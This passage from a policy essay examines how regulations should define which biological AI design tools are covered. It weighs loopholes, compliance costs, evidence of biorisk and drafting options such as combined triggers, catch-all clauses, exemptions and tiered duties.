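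Accidental gaps are much easier to find. RoseTTAFold, a widely used program for predicting protein structures, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP to train, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023). That is about 270 times less than the order's biological threshold. Its developers published it in 2021, two years before the order, so they can't have been trying to escape it.

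Accidental gaps and deliberate avoidance need different fixes. Drafters have to change a criterion that accidentally misses a small model. But if a developer has arranged its training to avoid a criterion, it may just rearrange the training to avoid a new one, so the law may need a clause about avoidance itself. For now, accidental gaps are the larger problem, because they already leave most biological tools outside the rules.

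Loopholes also differ in what a developer has to give up to use them. A developer may only have to change a product description to avoid a test of intended purpose. It can avoid the definition in the EU guidelines by leaving out English, which a protein model doesn't need. It could have avoided the one in the 2023 order by adding ordinary text, while keeping all of its biological data. To avoid a data test, however, it would have to remove the hazardous data from training, which is roughly what the regulator wants. If another laboratory later put the data back by fine-tuning, the test would cover that laboratory's model.

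A definition works reasonably well if the easiest way to keep a model outside it also makes the model less dangerous. This seems a better standard than whether the definition has loopholes, because all definitions do.

### The burden of a broad definition

One argument against broad definitions is that they would cover developers with small budgets, for whom compliance could be expensive. Moulange and colleagues compare RoseTTAFold, which they estimate cost about $10,000 to train, with GPT-4, which reportedly cost about $63 million. If complying with a new rule cost $50,000 per model, that would be less than 0.1% of GPT-4's training cost but five times RoseTTAFold's. A university group would also have to find the money in a grant that probably didn't budget for it.

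Controlled access is a more demanding duty than it sounds. Rivera explains that a group offering its model through a controlled interface has to pay for servers, build the interface and maintain it for years, usually without extra funding or staff. It may also have to decide which strangers to trust, which protein scientists aren't trained to do. Rivera worries that this could make access to science less equal, since a developer may find it easier to trust applicants from famous institutions.

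Without the weights, users can't fine-tune a model for their own problem or easily combine it with other programs. The web version of AlphaFold 3, for example, limited users to ten jobs a day and a fixed set of small molecules. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code, researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers hadn't had access to it, and argued that other groups would waste effort rebuilding the model. Others had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as the open-source OpenFold, so restricting one model may only delay the arrival of an unrestricted equivalent.

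Rivera concludes that controlled access isn't the right measure for current biological design tools, partly because nobody has clearly defined which threats it should prevent. He suggests that if later tools need it, the Department of Energy's national laboratories should host them, so that universities don't have to build their own systems. That would remove much of the cost objection, but it would only help developers that the US government was willing to support.

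Small projects can also move easily. RoseTTAFold needed eight graphics chips for four weeks, and a project of that size can go abroad with the researcher who runs it. Halstead and Moulange et al. both warn that developers might relocate to escape regulation, or that many countries would have to harmonise their laws to prevent it. They present relocation as a risk, not as something that has already happened. A paperwork requirement seems unlikely to make a professor emigrate, but a long delay before publication might affect where an international team releases its model.

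Enforcement would be difficult even if no developers relocated. Epoch AI's survey implies that scientists introduce more than 60 new biological models a month. An agency with 20 reviewers, each able to assess one model a month, would get through at most a third of them, and its backlog would keep growing. Moulange and colleagues point out that regulators would also struggle to consult so many developers. By comparison, the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments on AI initially involved only seven companies.

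By April 2025, 186 people had signed ten commitments on the responsible development of AI for protein design, according to Rivera. At a follow-up workshop, several protein designers argued that a design isn't a hazard until someone makes it, and that finding one that works still takes a lot of laboratory testing. Rivera replies that better tools will reduce the testing needed, and that it is safer to identify a threat at the design stage than to wait for someone to build it.

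Most of these objections are to expensive duties, so they aren't a strong reason to exempt a laboratory from telling the government that a sensitive model exists.

### How strong the evidence of risk is

The best-known sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin and colleagues, late 2024), concluded that existing chatbots and biological tools did not pose an immediate risk. It found only four published studies in which people tried to use chatbots to plan a biological attack. Three compared chatbots with the internet, and none of those three clearly showed a statistically significant increase in what people could do.

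The evidence on specialised tools was thinner. The sceptics argued that these tools often failed in unexpected ways, that useful data was scarce, and that making a harmful agent took laboratory skills and resources that software couldn't replace. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but said that dismissing it would be irresponsible. They recommended focusing more on models built or fine-tuned for biology and less on general-purpose models as a whole, which is almost the opposite of what recent US laws do.

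Brent and McKelvey (2025) have since disagreed, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that the danger has already grown. They want better benchmarks of whether a model can guide someone through the essential steps, but think broader measures may still be necessary. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a middle position, suggesting that AI's effect may not be transformative, but that AI could make practical know-how less of a barrier as biotechnology becomes more automated.

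The newer experiments support part of each view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, in controlled studies and benchmarks, AI appears to help substantially more than the internet alone, though larger studies are needed to confirm this. In a September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues distinguish work on a computer from work in a laboratory. In one 2026 study, novices using chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate on computational tasks related to biosecurity as novices with only the internet. But in a randomised trial with 153 participants, chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks, although novices using them made modest progress on intermediate steps.

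That trial is weak evidence about current chatbots because the ones it tested are now well over a year old. The sceptics' conclusion about chatbots looks dated, at least for computational work. Their doubts about specialised tools have held up better, because most of the new experiments measured what chatbots and agents add. Chan and colleagues note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory confirmation that it works.

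Uncertainty about which tools are dangerous is a better reason for lighter duties than for narrower definitions. Requiring a licence for every biological model would be hard to justify, but so would a rule that leaves the government unaware of most of them.

### Joining triggers with "or"

Several ways of drafting a definition can reduce these errors, though all of them make the law less predictable in some way. The simplest is to list several triggers and apply the rule to any model that meets at least one, so that a model missed by one trigger can still meet another. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed this in 2024, with triggers based on claimed capabilities, sensitive data and compute.

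Take two triggers, each of which misses 40% of dangerous tools and wrongly includes 10% of harmless ones, and suppose that their errors are independent. Joined by "or", they miss

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

of the dangerous tools and wrongly include

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%

of the harmless ones. Joined by "and", as in S. 5616, they would miss 64% and wrongly include only 1%.

Combining the 2023 order's test with the data test would cover five of the eight test models: the large ESM3, xTrimoPGLM-100B, Evo 2, the small predictor and the agent. It would not cover ESM3-open or AlphaFold 2, and Galactica's status would remain unclear. If both scale and sensitive data matter, the combination works better than either test alone.

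The drawback is that developers have to check every trigger, and a single vague one can make it unclear whether a model is covered. Adding "or has a capability of concern" would change the status of ESM3-open and AlphaFold 2 from "not covered" to "unclear". Drafters could avoid this by using measurable triggers to decide which developers must notify the agency, and having the agency assess capability afterwards.

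### Definitions an agency can update

An agency with the power to revise the definition can close gaps that open as technology changes. Rivera wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to consult scientists, companies and biosecurity experts regularly, then define the level of each capability that should trigger a review.

He also proposes that the White House science office write a narrow definition of computational pathogen research. Federally funded projects that met the definition would need a review before receiving money and tests before releasing a model. The July 2026 research policy took the opposite approach. If the definition could be updated, officials could act on the findings of the policy's monitoring group without replacing the policy.

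This flexibility makes it harder for developers to plan, because a model that is outside the rules when they apply for a grant may be covered by the time they publish. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the type of harm in the statute, letting the agency adjust only a published list of triggers, and requiring several months' notice of any change. The agency should also be able to lower thresholds as well as raise them, whereas the July 2026 FRONTIER Act only allows it to raise them.

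### A catch-all clause

A catch-all clause extends a rule to any other biological AI tool that the agency finds to pose a comparable risk. It counters deliberate avoidance most directly, because a developer can't plan its training to avoid a criterion that nobody has written yet. It also covers tools that the drafters didn't foresee. The EU guidelines' exception for unusual models is a limited version of such a clause.

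A clause that lets an agency regulate tools outside the published triggers creates more uncertainty than any other approach, because a developer could check every trigger, find that none applied, and still end up covered. The clause would be fairer if it took effect only after the agency had given written reasons, with a right of appeal and no penalties for anything the developer did before then.

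A narrower clause could apply only when a developer structured its training mainly to escape the law. Tax codes often contain similar rules. Honest developers would have less to worry about, but the agency would have to prove a motive. A company that added a trillion tokens of text to a protein model's training data could argue, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted the model to understand written instructions.

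A catch-all clause is useful as a backstop but works poorly as the main rule, because both versions depend on the agency finding the model in time. NTI notes that some companies keep their latest biological tools entirely private, which may prevent some misuse but also makes it harder to know what the tools can do. If a model's weights are already public when the agency decides to regulate it, the agency can't recall them.

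### Listed exemptions

Exemptions narrow a broad definition by removing tools it has no reason to cover. A law could cover every model trained on biological data and then exempt programs that only identify species, count cells or check the quality of a DNA reading. A developer could then quickly confirm that a listed tool is exempt, which no general phrase about risk would allow.

Exemptions also have to be defined, and those definitions have borderline cases of their own. The Frontier Model Forum mostly sets aside defensive and analytic tools, which is sensible for a research agenda. If a statute did the same, a developer could claim the exemption by describing a predictor as a classification tool, even if the predictor was an important part of a design chain.

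Exempting tools by function is still better than exempting people by occupation. An exemption for universities would be easy to apply and would help the developers who find compliance hardest, but it would remove most biological tools from the law, whatever they did. A safer exemption by function would cover a listed function only if the model hadn't been trained on sensitive pathogen data. It would exempt the yeast-enzyme program but not the small pathogen predictor, even if both came from the same laboratory.

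An imperfect exemption can still be worth having. If exemptions removed 20 of the 29 index tools that needed no action, and no others, the share of covered tools that are Red would rise from 23% to 35%. If they also removed one or two Red tools by mistake, the gain might not be worth it.

### Duties that rise with risk

The last approach changes what developers must do instead of which tools are covered. Developers of a broad group of tools would only have to notify the government, those with more worrying tools would have to assess the risks, and a few would have to accept tests or limits on access. Chan and colleagues recommend linking capability thresholds to proportionate responsibilities. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a broadly similar framework for managed access, which combines risk levels with access tiers and checks on whether users are legitimate.

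Graded duties make over-inclusion cheaper, so the outer definition can be broad enough to include small models. The index's figures can illustrate the saving. Suppose a notice takes 2 hours, a written risk assessment 20 and a full evaluation 200. If all 57 developers file a notice, the 28 with Red or Amber tools write an assessment, and the 13 with Red tools undergo an evaluation, the total is

(57 × 2) + (28 × 20) + (13 × 200) = 3,274 hours

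Evaluating all 57 tools would take 11,400 hours. If officials instead sorted the tools correctly, the 29 developers whose tools needed no action would lose only two hours each. These times are invented, and sorting the tools correctly is the difficult part.

A notice could be short, listing the type of training data, any base model, the main tasks, the capabilities the developer has tested, and the release plan. It should come before release, because 47 of the index's 57 tools (82.5%) had at least one open-source component, according to Chan and colleagues. Officials would also learn from notices about private tools that a search of published papers can't find, and researchers would get better evidence on how common worrying capabilities are.

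Some uncertainty would remain, because a developer would know that it had to file a notice but might not know whether the agency would ask for more. The agency could let developers go ahead if they heard nothing within 30 days. That would protect small laboratories from open-ended delays, but an understaffed agency would let some dangerous tools through because it hadn't reviewed them in time.

Halstead suggested a similar progression for governments. They would first review published work on existing tools, then consider deeper assessments or voluntary guidance, and require approval before publication only if especially risky tools made it necessary. This sequence suits the current evidence, but governments have to go through it faster than the tools develop. If a government waited for proof of harm before asking for notices, it would be the last to learn about the most dangerous models.
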